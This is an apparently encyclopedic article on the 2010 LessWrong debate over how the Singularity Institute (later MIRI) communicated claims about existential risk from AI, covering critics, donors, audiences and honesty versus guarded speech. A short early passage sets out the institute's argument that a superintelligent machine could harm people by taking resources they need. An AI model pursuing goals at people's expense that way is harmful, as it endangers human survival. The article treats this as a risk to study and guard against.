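# Public relations and existential-risk organisations: the 2010 debate on outreach and what followed

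## The organisations, their audiences and their outreach in 2010

Existential risks are dangers that could end human history or permanently ruin its prospects. The small organisations that study them depend on outsiders for money, recruits and political support. Since at least 2010 they have argued over how much effort to put into seeking that help, and how plainly to state conclusions that most listeners find hard to believe. In this debate, public relations covers everything that shapes how outsiders see such an organisation, including what its staff write on internet forums.

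The argument became public in August 2010, when a contributor to LessWrong, a forum on rationality, wrote that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the best-known organisation working on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), made claims so implausible that it put people off the whole subject. The institute was a nonprofit with about four full-time employees, and in 2013 it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Most of the people who joined in already knew one another's vocabulary and the institute's day-to-day work, both of which a newcomer needs to know to follow the debate.

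### Existential risk and Friendly AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims can recover. For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that it would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons does not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

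Bostrom's candidates for existential risks included nuclear war, engineered viruses and a badly programmed superintelligence. He also listed the chance that the world is a computer simulation that somebody might switch off. He conceded that some readers would find this frivolous next to nuclear war, but he thought it "intellectually dishonest" to leave it out without a refutation. LessWrong's members argued over the same choice between candour and seeming sensible eight years later. Bostrom wanted more research on existential risks, which he said had received less scholarly attention than the life-habits of the dung fly. He also wanted public awareness, so that political debate about countermeasures could begin.

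The Singularity Institute concentrated on the risk from superintelligence. Its reasoning started from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to improve themselves, and would then keep finding further improvements until they left human intelligence far behind. Later writers called this event the Singularity, which gave the institute its name. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) explained the institute's fear of it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They dismissed the robot rebellion of films and argued that a superintelligent machine could be deadly without malice, because people need energy and materials to survive and the machine might use those resources for something else.

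The institute's answer was Friendly AI, which Yudkowsky and his co-authors defined as AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while the system rewrites itself. In their illustration, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die; a machine with the right goals should likewise decline to change them. Choosing those goals is difficult because human values are complicated and nobody can work them out by introspection. The term dates back at least to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), and its capital letter distinguishes it from ordinary friendliness. A Friendly AI promotes humane values but, according to the wiki entry *friendly artificial intelligence*, need not be personable or even sentient. Researchers have mostly used the term "AI alignment" since about 2015.

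### The Singularity Institute up to 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's (2024) account of its history, the original plan was to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky looked into the question properly, he decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such a machine safe.

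The institute was just Yudkowsky for about its first four years. It started to grow in 2004, and by 2006 it put more effort into outreach than research, which remained true until early 2013, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. MIRI's later account describes the period from roughly 2006 to 2012 as an attempt to establish communities and fields of inquiry, some focused on existential risk and others on good reasoning in general. Communication was therefore already most of the institute's work when critics questioned in 2010 whether it communicated well.

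The institute's most visible outreach was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it started at Stanford University in 2006 with the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. A writer for We Blog the World who had helped to market the first Summit said one of the aims was to raise public awareness of radical technologies. Admission was free until 2008. By October 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498, and more than 800 people attended the New York meeting, according to Myers's Forbes article *Machine Intelligence* (2009). The institute held the 2010 Summit in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August. Kurzweil spoke again, and the organisers also booked James Randi, a stage magician famous for debunking paranormal claims.

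Visitors to the Summit heard the case for AI risk alongside talks on other subjects. The New York programme had included Aubrey de Grey on defeating ageing and the philosopher David Chalmers, who had advised the makers of the *Matrix* films. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* called the 2010 meeting the leading forum for "serious discussion of incredible things", under a headline about whether futurists were leading everyone to a "nerdocalypse". A more critical correspondent for The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, watched attendees at one Summit crowd round the famous speakers and wrote of "celebrity worship". These are the impressions of single reporters and not evidence of what the audience came to believe, but they show how little control the institute had over the setting in which newspaper readers first came across its ideas.

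The other channels relied on Yudkowsky's writing. In 2009 he completed the Sequences, a large collection of online essays on how to reason well. The institute founded the forum LessWrong in the same year, and it grew up around readers of the essays, dozens of whom met at the 2009 Summit. In early 2010 Yudkowsky began to publish *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel in which a Harry raised by a scientist investigates magic by experiment. People could read much of the novel and the essays without being asked to believe anything about AI.

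People outside the circle nonetheless judged the institute by this material. In June 2010 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the institute as a place to donate in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He wrote that his only knowledge of the issue came from reading LessWrong and a related blog, Overcoming Bias, and from talking to the institute's president, Michael Vassar. He believed that the risks of AI were enormous and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

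Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, in part to study existential risks, according to the wiki entry *existential risk*. It shared many ideas and some authors with the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky, for example, contributed two chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press in 2008. But Bostrom and his colleagues could issue a technical report on brain emulation under the name of a famous university, while the Singularity Institute published its 2010 overview of AI risk itself. Oxford's reputation gave people with no time to check the arguments an obvious reason to listen to Bostrom's group, whereas they would listen to the Singularity Institute only if its people or their writing impressed them.

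### Who was supposed to listen

"Outreach" can mean approaching any of several audiences, and much of the 2010 debate depends on which one a speaker had in mind.

In its own plans, the institute gave priority to potential researchers. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that they were "too small to carry out all the needed research ourselves" and hoped to get others started. They wanted computer scientists to study programs that modify themselves while keeping their goals, neuroscientists to look into emulating human brains, and economists and game theorists to model how AI might develop. In early 2011 staff described their work to Karnofsky, whose notes on the conversation (Karnofsky 2011) include the heading "evangelism". This meant getting more people interested, as groundwork for a team that might one day build a Friendly AI. Such a team needs only a few unusually able people, so a message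 that attracts them can still succeed even if it repels most readers.

Donors were also few. In *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor went through the institute's tax filings and found that three people gave a total of $323,000 in 2007, most of that year's public support. Thiel alone gave $250,000 in the year before Karnofsky's interview. Staff told Karnofsky that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days going round the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found none, and became a donor. People with less time relied on advisers such as GiveWell, which wrote its 2010 post because its followers kept asking about the institute.

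Established academics could help without working on the problem themselves. If they took it seriously in print, others would conclude that it was respectable, and they were well placed to find any flaws in it. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman of the institute were trying to get its ideas into academic publications, partly for prestige. The Singularity Institute (2011) listed its help with Chalmers's philosophical paper on the Singularity as one of its successes. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted an entire issue to responses to that paper.

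The institute expected much less from government officials. In 2001 Yudkowsky had predicted that any rules Congress adopted on AI would turn out "completely unworkable". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard quoted this prediction in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) and called the institute's neglect of the political process a fundamental error. By 2010 the institute's position had softened a little. Yudkowsky and colleagues still thought that a treaty restricting AI would be difficult to enforce, but they listed methods of international cooperation and ways to avoid an arms race among the topics that deserved study.

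The remaining audience was the general public, whose attention Bostrom had wanted for the sake of political debate. The institute hoped for little from politics, so it had less use for that attention. The public still mattered because every other audience comes from it. An invitation to the Summit, which the Lifeboat Foundation posted for the institute, listed scientists, engineers, reporters, philosophers, policy specialists and entrepreneurs as fellow attendees.

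Anyone could read LessWrong, so a remark that Yudkowsky aimed at potential recruits also reached donors, professors and curious readers. An organisation with separate channels could have spoken boldly to one group and cautiously to another, but the Singularity Institute did much of its talking in this one open forum.

### Inferential distance

Both sides of the debate drew on the idea of inferential distance from the Sequences, which is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's conclusion. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Yudkowsky (2007) gave the example of a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation of the facts. This satisfies a physicist, who has learned from the history of science why simplicity should count for so much. Someone without that background finds the remark only mildly interesting and, seeing the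 biologist treat it as decisive, concludes that he is infatuated with a pet theory, while the biologist decides that the other person is an idiot.

Yudkowsky's rather speculative evolutionary explanation was that everyone in a band of hunter-gatherers shared the same background knowledge, so a person who said something strange with no visible support really was lying or foolish, and people still react accordingly. The practical advice does not depend on this explanation. A speaker has to start from what the audience already believes and supply each step in turn, because at any gap the audience "just thinks you're crazy".

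A listener can fail to follow the case for Friendly AI at several points. They have to accept that machines could improve themselves, that the improvement could be too fast for anyone to correct mistakes, that a machine with almost any goal would compete with people for resources, and that somebody can usefully work on its motives decades in advance. Donating to a small nonprofit in California makes sense only to someone who accepts all four claims, so a request for funds sounds odd to a person who hears it before the argument.

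Yudkowsky knew that such ideas could provoke hostility as well as boredom. He had earlier ranked futurist ideas by "shock level", or how far they were from what a person is used to, and warned that a gap of four levels "can get you burned at the stake". Readers who wanted the institute to speak more guardedly could therefore quote its founder, as could those who thought it only needed to explain itself at greater length.

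### What an hour of communication cost

Staff told Karnofsky that the institute had only four full-time employees: Yudkowsky on about $80,000 a year, Vassar on $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey on $50,000 and Salamon on $36,000. Visiting fellows, most of whom received only room and board, cost another $15,000 or so a month. Staff put total spending at around $500,000 a year, and both sides agreed to leave the figures as rough estimates. According to the 2010 tax filing, in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, the institute spent $644,669 that year and took in $914,898, of which $756,002 came from contributions and $158,891 from its programmes. In earlier years all the programme income had come from the Summit, which by 2010 earned slightly more than it cost.

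At 2,000 working hours a year, Yudkowsky's salary came to about $40 an hour. That figure understates what the institute would have lost by diverting staff to public relations. Its four full-time staff had about 8,000 working hours a year between them, so one person spending a day a week on public relations would have used 5 per cent of that time. Hiring a specialist at Willey's salary would have added about 8 per cent to the year's spending.

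The institute could probably have found the money. It ended 2010 with a surplus of $270,229, and when Karnofsky asked a few months later whether more funding would let it expand, staff said they had no immediate plans for more. Skilled people were harder to find, and no new employee could take over Yudkowsky's own writing, which was what the critics cared about most. He was both the institute's leading theorist of Friendly AI and its most widely read author. Making his posts easier to accept would have taken time from the theory, or from the essays and the novel that were bringing readers in.

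## The August 2010 post: do unbelievable claims put people off the whole subject?

The complaint came up in July 2010, in a LessWrong discussion about whether the Singularity Institute deserved funding. One member argued that the institute was valuable simply because it drew attention to Friendly AI. A graduate student in pure mathematics, writing as multifoliaterose, answered that not all publicity is good publicity. He said that most people he had met outside the forum who had heard of the institute thought it was full of crazy people, and that some of them had science doctorates from leading universities. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, suggested he raise this with the institute, and he began corresponding with its president, Michael Vassar.

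The answer did not satisfy him, and in mid-August he made his case at length in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010). The institute's staff were busy running that year's Singularity Summit, and one commenter could not decide whether attacking the institute's public relations that week was ironic or Machiavellian. A few days later multifoliaterose, commenting on GiveWell's blog as Jonah S., mentioned that he had written the post.

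### From one disbelieved claim to the whole cause

Most of the forum wanted more people to think seriously about existential risk, and the argument starts from that aim. Talking about the risk achieves this only if the audience believes the speaker. Multifoliaterose thought that people who disbelieve a speaker come away less willing to consider the subject than they were before.

He took the mechanism from Yvain, another LessWrong writer, who had compared the brain to the forum's karma system, in which readers vote posts and comments up or down. In Yvain's picture, people keep a running score for whole categories. They mark down "Palestinians" when they hear about a terrorist attack by a Palestinian, or mark up "atheism" when they enjoy a witty remark by Richard Dawkins. By the same process, a listener who finds one of a speaker's claims unbelievable marks down the speaker's other claims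 and, if they know the speaker campaigns against existential risk, marks down that cause too. This effect can be called spillover.

Multifoliaterose's argument implies that a claim about one's own importance does more damage than an equally improbable claim about the future of technology. Yvain had also asked why people believe in conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001, when such beliefs make most of society think them stupid. He answered that believers get to feel important for having worked out a secret that everyone else is too complacent to see. Multifoliaterose thought that listeners suspect this motive whenever someone makes a grand claim, whether or not the speaker has it, and that people are strongly disposed to distrust anyone who seems to be seeking undeserved status.

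The damage then spreads to people who never reacted to the claims themselves. They see that others find the claims ridiculous, and they avoid the subject because they don't want to be associated with it.

All of these steps can happen even if the original claim is true. Listeners who can't check it can only go by how it sounds, so a speaker who is right about everything can still leave an audience less inclined to work on the risk, and so increase the risk. Multifoliaterose believed that Yudkowsky had done this. He also wrote that donating to the institute probably made matters worse on balance, and he proposed conditions that donors should set.

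The direction of the effect mattered a great deal to people who reasoned as the institute's donors did. In the comments at GiveWell, Paul Crowley made the common argument that even a fairly small reduction in existential risk would do more good than the most efficient charity for people alive today. On this argument, donors to the institute need not be confident of success, only expect some reduction in risk. Multifoliaterose accepted this, but replied that in practice one has to take special care to check that an organisation is making a positive difference at all. With stakes so large, a tiny increase in risk would do as much harm as a tiny reduction would do good.

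### The meteorite and the mathematics students

Multifoliaterose's main example was a video in which Yudkowsky said what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Vassar would take over "responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety". Marcello Herreshoff would have the job of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up, but at present Yudkowsky knew of nobody else who could take over the project. Multifoliaterose wrote that people could easily take this as a claim that Yudkowsky's work was worth more to humanity than that of almost everyone else alive. Even if that were true, listeners did not have the information to verify it.

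A commenter called JRMayne did construe it that way. He compared Yudkowsky to Zaphod Beeblebrox, a character in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* who enters a machine that drives people mad by showing them their place in the universe, and learns that he is the most important person in it. Yudkowsky complained that readers could not tell "could be construed as" from "Eliezer claimed", and told multifoliaterose to remember this the next time he worried about damaging an important cause. JRMayne answered that he had formed his opinion from Yudkowsky's own statements, which he understood to mean that Friendly AI was the most important project in history and that Yudkowsky was the person most likely to complete it. He asked which of these claims Yudkowsky rejected.

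Elsewhere in the exchange Yudkowsky asked whether speakers should avoid any premise from which a listener might draw an absurd conclusion. The post has no good answer to this. The meteorite remark was about succession at a very small organisation, and Yudkowsky could easily have left it out. But anyone who knew what the institute thought of its own work could still have reached JRMayne's conclusion, and Yudkowsky could not have dropped the premises behind it without changing what the institute stood for.

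The video itself probably put few people off. A commenter found that it had about 500 views on YouTube and guessed that most came from sympathetic LessWrong readers. Multifoliaterose agreed, but said he had chosen it as a very concrete example and that milder statements of the same kind had spread more widely. Someone else was waiting for an acquaintance to bring up Yudkowsky's remark that parents are lousy if they do not sign their children up for cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. He could only reply that even Yudkowsky sometimes says stupid things.

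Multifoliaterose's evidence that such remarks did harm came from his graduate school department, where he had met many smart people who he wished would take existential risk more seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. As Multifoliaterose understood it, they had taken some of the claims for status-seeking, which made them doubt all the others. He believed they were now less inclined to think about existential risk than before they had heard of Yudkowsky.

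He could directly observe only that the students did not believe Yudkowsky. The rest of his claim is his interpretation of their reasons and a guess about what they would have thought otherwise. He gave no numbers, and he did not report asking anyone about existential risk before and after they came across Yudkowsky.

There were other possible causes. Nesov had argued in July that people would have called Friendly AI crazy fifteen years earlier, whoever presented it, and that the institute inherited this reputation from the idea. Multifoliaterose had agreed that craziness was the default impression. Someone else there had found that academics often could not tell the institute from Singularity University, a separate venture associated with Ray Kurzweil that charged $25,000 for a two-month course. In August, a commenter named SarahC wrote that public relations was only part of the problem,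 because the institute did not have enough justification for its claims. She pointed out that researchers who study epidemics have to get through peer review and win government grants, so "their PR is better by necessity". Multifoliaterose agreed completely and added that he would not fund the institute even if it had no public relations problem.

Two commenters did give first-hand evidence that people avoid the association. One loved Yudkowsky's writing but felt an urge to keep a distance from him when talking to anyone whose respect he wanted. He blamed what Yudkowsky said more than how he said it, and thought Yudkowsky would have drawn nearly as much criticism if he had always been "dignified and measured". The other had wondered whether to keep commenting after a recent quarrel in which Yudkowsky deleted a post by a well-liked member, Roko, who then left. He wrote that an outsider who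 read about that episode would be irrational not to suspect a cult. Someone replied that hardly anybody at the Summit would have heard of it unless they already read LessWrong.

The thread offers less evidence that disbelief spread to the cause itself. A member called XiXiDu posted scornful remarks about Yudkowsky collected over a few weeks, at least one of which relied on a false story about Yudkowsky's programming experience. A critic objected that a hand-picked list proves little, and that one would need to know what percentage of a given group reacted badly and why. A bigger problem for the spillover theory is that, according to XiXiDu, everyone he quoted worked directly on reducing existential risks, so their low opinion of Yudkowsky had not put them off the cause.

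JRMayne had done the same. He would not give to the institute, but he called existential risk serious and under-discussed. The commenter who had thought of leaving, and who considered the post's main point "if anything, an understatement", said that Yudkowsky and other writers had persuaded him to take technological risks much more seriously. In each of these cases, disbelief extended to the person or the organisation but not to the subject. This is only weak evidence that disbelief does not spread to the subject, however, since people who had written off the entire subject were unlikely to be reading a long thread about it. Multifoliaterose described himself as an intermediate case. He had seen early on that there was something important in what Yudkowsky said, but the outlandish claims had made him slower to think seriously about existential risk.

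### Readers whom the same writing won over

One reader had the opposite experience to the mathematics students. The reader first heard of the institute in late 2006 or early 2007, on the blog Overcoming Bias, which listed it as Yudkowsky's employer. The reader thought Yudkowsky's essays on rationality were by "somebody who knew how to think", and so was happy to hear him out on any subject, however outlandish. The reader asked why other people, if they were so smart, could not "just read the darn sequences".

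Multifoliaterose replied that he had said only that Yudkowsky's outlandish claims repelled people on average, not that Yudkowsky repelled everybody. Settling that would take numbers, which neither of them had.

Others in the thread tried to explain the difference. One pointed out that the essays take a lot of effort to read, and even a moderately sceptical person may not be willing to make it. Another thought that people who find the idea by themselves can feel clever, while those who hear about it from a friend also hear a hint that they should have worked it out already. Rejecting the idea is the easiest way for them to avoid that embarrassment. If so, a personal recommendation could fail even when the recommended speaker has said nothing strange.

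The order in which people meet the material probably matters too. The convert had read many careful essays before reaching the strange claims. Somebody who first hears of Yudkowsky through the meteorite remark has no earlier reason to think well of him, and may never read the essays. Both let their opinion of one thing he has said shape their opinion of the rest. This habit worried multifoliaterose, but it had also helped the institute win supporters.

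Multifoliaterose thought it was no more reasonable to trust people on one subject because they were brilliant at another. In a second post, *Other Existential Risks* (17 August 2010), he described how Yudkowsky had answered a member who asked why anyone should believe the institute. Yudkowsky told him to read the essays on quantum mechanics and then discuss them with his smart friends, who he said would fall far short of LessWrong's standards of rationality. Multifoliaterose took this to mean that people should believe the institute because its staff were very clever. As a counterexample, he gave Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, who left his research institute in 1970, founded an ecological group and came to think mathematics less worthwhile than the survival of the human species. A colleague remembered him as "politically illiterate". A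 commenter objected that the institute claimed to be rational, which is different from being brilliant, and that Grothendieck was a poor example of a rational person.

The second post also shifted the complaint from Yudkowsky's remarks about himself to the institute's confidence in its priorities. Multifoliaterose thought the institute could credibly say that AI was the best existential risk for it to work on, but could not credibly express confidence in that claim, because as far as he knew it had never published a quantitative comparison with the other risks.

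As multifoliaterose understood their correspondence, Vassar thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to have worthwhile thoughts about existential risk. Multifoliaterose said he might have misunderstood, and asked Vassar to clarify his position publicly.

Vassar's view implies that strange claims are a useful filter. That is true only if the filter lets good reasoners through, and multifoliaterose thought it mainly selected for nonconformity. Most of the equally intelligent people he knew were much less open to odd ideas than he was. He agreed that they dismissed Yudkowsky too quickly, but did not think this made them irrational in general. People who make strange-sounding claims are usually not worth listening to, and someone who hears them all out can waste years on subjects like flying saucers. Anyone who claims to be the most important person alive is far more likely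 to be a poseur than right, so a casual observer who draws that conclusion is reasoning well from what little they know.

He suggested that a person might then have had to be in the top 1 per cent of the population for nonconformity to take an interest in existential risk, and that with better public relations the top 5 per cent would do. He did not know whether these figures were right, but if they were, more credible speakers could have drawn on five times as many people.

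### Which audience counts

Yudkowsky was less interested in how many people he reached. He wrote in the thread that he would rather have "a few really good rationalists as allies" than many mediocre ones who think "oh, cool" and do nothing. He asked readers to think of him as concerned with the top 5 per cent rather than the average case. He still cared how fast ideas spread, because that determined the size of the population that the 5 per cent came from.

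This last point brings him closer to his critic, because a remark that drives away half the audience also drives away half of the best people in it, unless the best people are harder to put off. Vassar apparently thought they were. Multifoliaterose had the impression that Yudkowsky's strange-sounding remarks also alienated very good rationalists unusually often.

He added that some people matter however well or badly they reason. He argued that anyone who cares about existential risk should care what politicians think of it, and he doubted that many members of the US Congress would meet Yudkowsky's standard. One participant expected nothing from Congress, since it had dismissed prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, as "terror markets". Another answered that voters choose the person who can start a nuclear war, so it would be dangerous to ignore 95 per cent of them. That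 is a good reason to talk to the public about nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for talking to them about Friendly AI, a technical problem that the institute hoped a small team would solve.

A newcomer to the forum asked why it mattered whether laypeople knew about the risk of a badly built AI. Individuals can do something about global warming by using less energy or voting differently, the newcomer argued, but avoiding a badly built AI seemed to be a job for "a clique of computer and cognitive scientists". The most specific reply listed government funding agencies and the legislators who influence them, technology companies, investors, military decision-makers and bright young people choosing a career. Few of these were AI researchers, but each could affect who did the research and how much money they had. Another reply said that the public also influences the outcome by deciding which institutions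 it regards as prestigious.

The newcomer thought that money was a separate matter. To a fundraiser, somebody who thinks the organisation is nuts is no worse than somebody who has never heard of it, since neither will donate. An organisation can therefore raise more money by polarising opinion. The argument relies on nobody being able to give a charity less than nothing, however much they despise it. Suppose that people give only when their enthusiasm passes some high threshold, and that nearly everyone starts far below it. Then a message that pushes a few people over the threshold raises money, no matter how much it lowers everyone else's enthusiasm.

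The institute's accounts fit this description fairly well. Staff told Karnofsky in early 2011 that they had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, so Thiel's $250,000 was between 36 and 50 per cent of the total. One commenter under the August post suggested that Yudkowsky might never have won Thiel's backing if he had put less effort into rational argument and more into being persuasive.

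When the people put off can do more than withhold money, the harm is not limited to lost donations. A professor can advise students against a field, and a voter can oppose a policy. Multifoliaterose had such losses in mind, as well as the loss of researchers who might otherwise have joined. Polarisation has a further drawback, which one commenter described as "mild contempt". People draw attention to what they hate by arguing with it, but they ignore what they find slightly ridiculous.

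### A worked example: listeners attracted and repelled

An example with invented numbers illustrates what the two sides disagreed about. A speaker addresses 1,000 people, and the talk attracts 50, repels 400 and leaves 550 unmoved. For each person attracted, the chance of ever contributing money or work rises from 1 to 11 per cent, so the expected gain from this group is 50 × 0.10, or 5 contributors.

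Suppose first that the repelled listeners also started with a 1 per cent chance of contributing, and that the talk halves it. The expected loss is 400 × 0.005, or 2 contributors, so the talk does more good than harm. That would be true even if the talk repelled these 400 people completely, because the expected loss would then be only 4 contributors. This illustrates the newcomer's point about fundraising, that an organisation loses nothing by offending people who were never going to help.

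If the repelled listeners are more like the mathematics students, and their chance of contributing falls from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, the talk loses 400 × 0.02, or 8 contributors, and does net harm. In general, a talk does net harm when the number of people repelled, multiplied by the average drop in their chance of contributing, exceeds the number attracted multiplied by the average rise in theirs. With 50 attracted and 400 repelled, this happens when the average drop exceeds 1.25 percentage points.

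Three other points from the debate can change the answer again. Each repelled listener might lower two acquaintances' chances of contributing by a quarter of a percentage point each. Half of the repelled listeners might have rejected the subject whoever spoke to them. Or each contributor gained might be worth two of those lost.

| Invented assumptions | Gain | Loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
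| Repelled listeners' chance falls from 1% to 0.5% | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| It falls from 3% to 1% | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| It falls from 3% to 1%, and each puts off two acquaintances | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| It falls from 3% to 1%, but half would have rejected the subject anyway | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| It falls from 3% to 1%, but each contributor gained is worth two lost | 10 | 8 | +2 |

Most positions in the thread correspond to a choice among these values. Vassar, if multifoliaterose reported him correctly, thought the people repelled had almost nothing to contribute. Yudkowsky gave more weight to each person gained. Nesov's argument in July implies that much of the loss would have happened without the institute. Multifoliaterose thought the people repelled were numerous and promising, and that their reaction spread to others. Carl Shulman, who worked at the institute, granted that it had somewhat harmed the reputation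 of existential risk reduction but estimated that its overall effect was positive. Multifoliaterose reported this estimate in his post and said reasonable people could disagree. Nobody in the exchange had measured any of these quantities, though researchers have since run experiments on how a speaker's credibility affects an audience.

Even if the total effect was positive, part of the complaint would remain. If multifoliaterose's guesses about nonconformity were right, 10 people in an audience of 1,000 would listen to the institute as it was, and 50 would listen to a more credible one. An institute that persuaded the 10 and harmed nobody would do some good but miss 40 people it might have won over. Shulman's estimate is evidence against the claim that donations did harm, but not against the more modest claim that the institute could do much better. The modest claim is also easier to believe,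 because it does not require anyone to have turned against the subject.

Some readers thought the post was bad public relations. One found that it was the eighth result in a Google search for "existential risk", so newcomers might see infighting before the arguments. Multifoliaterose agreed that it should not rank so high, but thought the benefits of posting outweighed the drawbacks. By October he was less pleased with his approach. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* he called his sequence of posts a failure in one sense, and noted the irony that the first had urged the institute's staff to pay more attention to public relations. In February 2014 he added a note to the top of the original post, saying he had since discovered that his picture of the institute had been "somewhat unrepresentative". He still thought his concerns were legitimate, but less important than he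 had believed in 2010.

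## The proposed remedy: guarded speech, conditional donations or a different speaker

In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, multifoliaterose advised donors to stop giving to the Singularity Institute, tell it why, and promise to fund it if and only if it required its staff to show "a high degree of vigilance" about claims that people would not believe. He recommended this even to readers who agreed with Shulman that the institute did more good than harm, because he thought a donation was worth more if it also improved the institute's behaviour.

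### What the condition would have required

Whether he was right depends on how likely the institute was to give in. Suppose careful speech would have made each dollar twice as useful, and that money withheld does nothing. An unconditional dollar does one unit of good, while a conditional dollar does two units if the institute agrees and none if it refuses. Setting the condition does more good on average only if the chance of agreement is above one half. If the donor can give the withheld dollar to another charity that is four-fifths as good, the chance only has to be above one in six. Anyone who thought, as multifoliaterose did, that the institute was doing net harm should have withheld the money whether or not it agreed.

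A supporter with $100 to give had almost no chance of changing how the institute spoke. Thiel could have changed it, but the way it spoke had evidently not put him off.

When someone asked Multifoliaterose whether he would make the promise himself, he answered that more careful speech would not be enough for him. The institute would also have to be as open as GiveWell, which meant answering criticism in public, posting detailed plans and seeking the opinions of specialists. If it did so, he would donate and urge others to do the same. Until then he preferred to wait for a better organisation.

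The condition was also vague. When a commenter asked which other claims people found unbelievable, multifoliaterose could name only one more that staff had made publicly, that people would build human-level AI within the century. Others suggested the belief in many universes and the idea that a small team would build AI in secret. The institute could have stopped mentioning many universes, since its argument did not need them, but it could hardly have stopped saying that AI might arrive within a century, because that was its reason for asking for money now.

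When questioned, he restated the rule as a demand that staff not express controversial views "without substantiating them with abundant evidence". This differs from the demand in the post, which applied no matter how well supported a claim was.

### Honesty and restraint

One commenter objected to the whole approach, writing that people who hold back true claims to protect their credibility are on the way to "emotional manipulation". The commenter asked whether the institute would also be right to assert popular falsehoods if these made people listen. Multifoliaterose answered that it is sometimes right to speak the truth even when it damages one's image, and that one has to decide case by case. In this case he felt "no squeamishness" about pressing Yudkowsky to stop making certain claims in public, even ones Yudkowsky sincerely believed. Another participant argued that keeping quiet about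 a controversial subject is safer than lying about it, because opponents can expose a falsehood.

Guarded speech also carried risks. A donor called Jordan wished the institute would tone down its claims, but said that many newcomers who read the mild new statements and then found the extreme old ones would conclude that a cult was polishing its image. Jordan added that discussing the policy in public, as they were doing, could make the institute look manipulative.

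The two then looked for wording that was both modest and honest. Multifoliaterose suggested that Yudkowsky admit that his views sounded "out there" and say he had thought about them hard. Jordan found that such phrases increased his doubts, and preferred the manner of a scientist who distrusts a surprising result but stands by it because of the evidence. His version began "It's hard for me to come to terms with". A speaker who has long been convinced can't honestly say that, so they changed it to "It took me a long time to come to terms with". This exchange is the thread's most useful guidance on how to speak, because the final wording softens the claim without misreporting what the speaker believes.

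Others thought any softening would backfire because audiences notice evasion. One had watched Yudkowsky's video debates expecting him to back-pedal whenever a question had no sane-sounding answer. He answered directly each time and, to this viewer, sounded reasonable. The viewer argued that the public despises politicians and lawyers for saying what they don't believe, and tolerates them only as a necessary evil. Since nobody yet considered existential risk researchers necessary, the viewer reasoned, the public wouldn't tolerate insincerity from them. MIRI defended blunt speech in similar terms when it turned to public outreach in 2023.

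A sceptic replied that people say they hate politicians "and then vote for them anyway". Not every viewer had a good impression of Yudkowsky, either. Another commenter had watched him "completely confuse and irritate" the writer Robert Wright in one of these debates, and a third pointed to hostile remarks under a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, left by viewers who disliked Yudkowsky's confidence. The admiring viewer's argument is about insincerity, and a speaker can be sincere without sounding certain.

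### What a speaker may leave unsaid

A charity that asks for money is less free to stay quiet. One commenter wrote that even if Yudkowsky had never mentioned the importance of his work, some potential donor was bound to ask whether it did more for humanity than what everybody else was doing. He could hardly reply that he wouldn't say because he lacked the evidence to convince a typical smart person.

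Multifoliaterose answered that revealing certain information only if asked was standard practice in public relations. He also thought that the donor's question conflated a person's importance with the good an extra donation would do. He believed that some politicians were worth more to humanity than all existential risk researchers combined, but that existential risk was the cause that could make best use of extra money. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky could have told donors that their next dollar would do most good at the institute without comparing his own importance with anyone's.

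Nesov, who appears by name in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, objected even to a change of tone. He argued that people can't choose how confident they are, only how confident they seem, and that altering this is "equivalent to lying". A programmer in the August thread pointed out that listeners don't read confidence so literally. His non-technical colleagues complained that he said "maybe" and "probably" too often, as if certainty showed moral fibre. Nesov replied that a lie was still a lie if people misunderstood it or didn't notice it.

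In October multifoliaterose gave a better answer, which was to give the reasons first and the conclusion last. A speaker who does this seems less certain, at least at first, than one who opens with the conclusion, even though both say the same things. He thought this order was not deceptive and made for a more rational discussion.

This meets Nesov's objection as long as the speaker does reach the conclusion. Whether a speaker who stops short of it misleads the listener depends on what the listener is about to do. A visitor to the Summit loses nothing by never hearing who would succeed Yudkowsky. But a donor who hears only that the institute studies the risks of AI, and not that its staff hope to do preparatory work for a team that would build an AI, is paying for a plan nobody has described to them. Waiting to be asked also works less well on the internet than in conversation, since anyone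 could find Yudkowsky's earlier statements with a search. The distinction between not volunteering a claim and denying it therefore justifies leaving out the meteorite remark, but not the beliefs on which the institute based its appeal for money.

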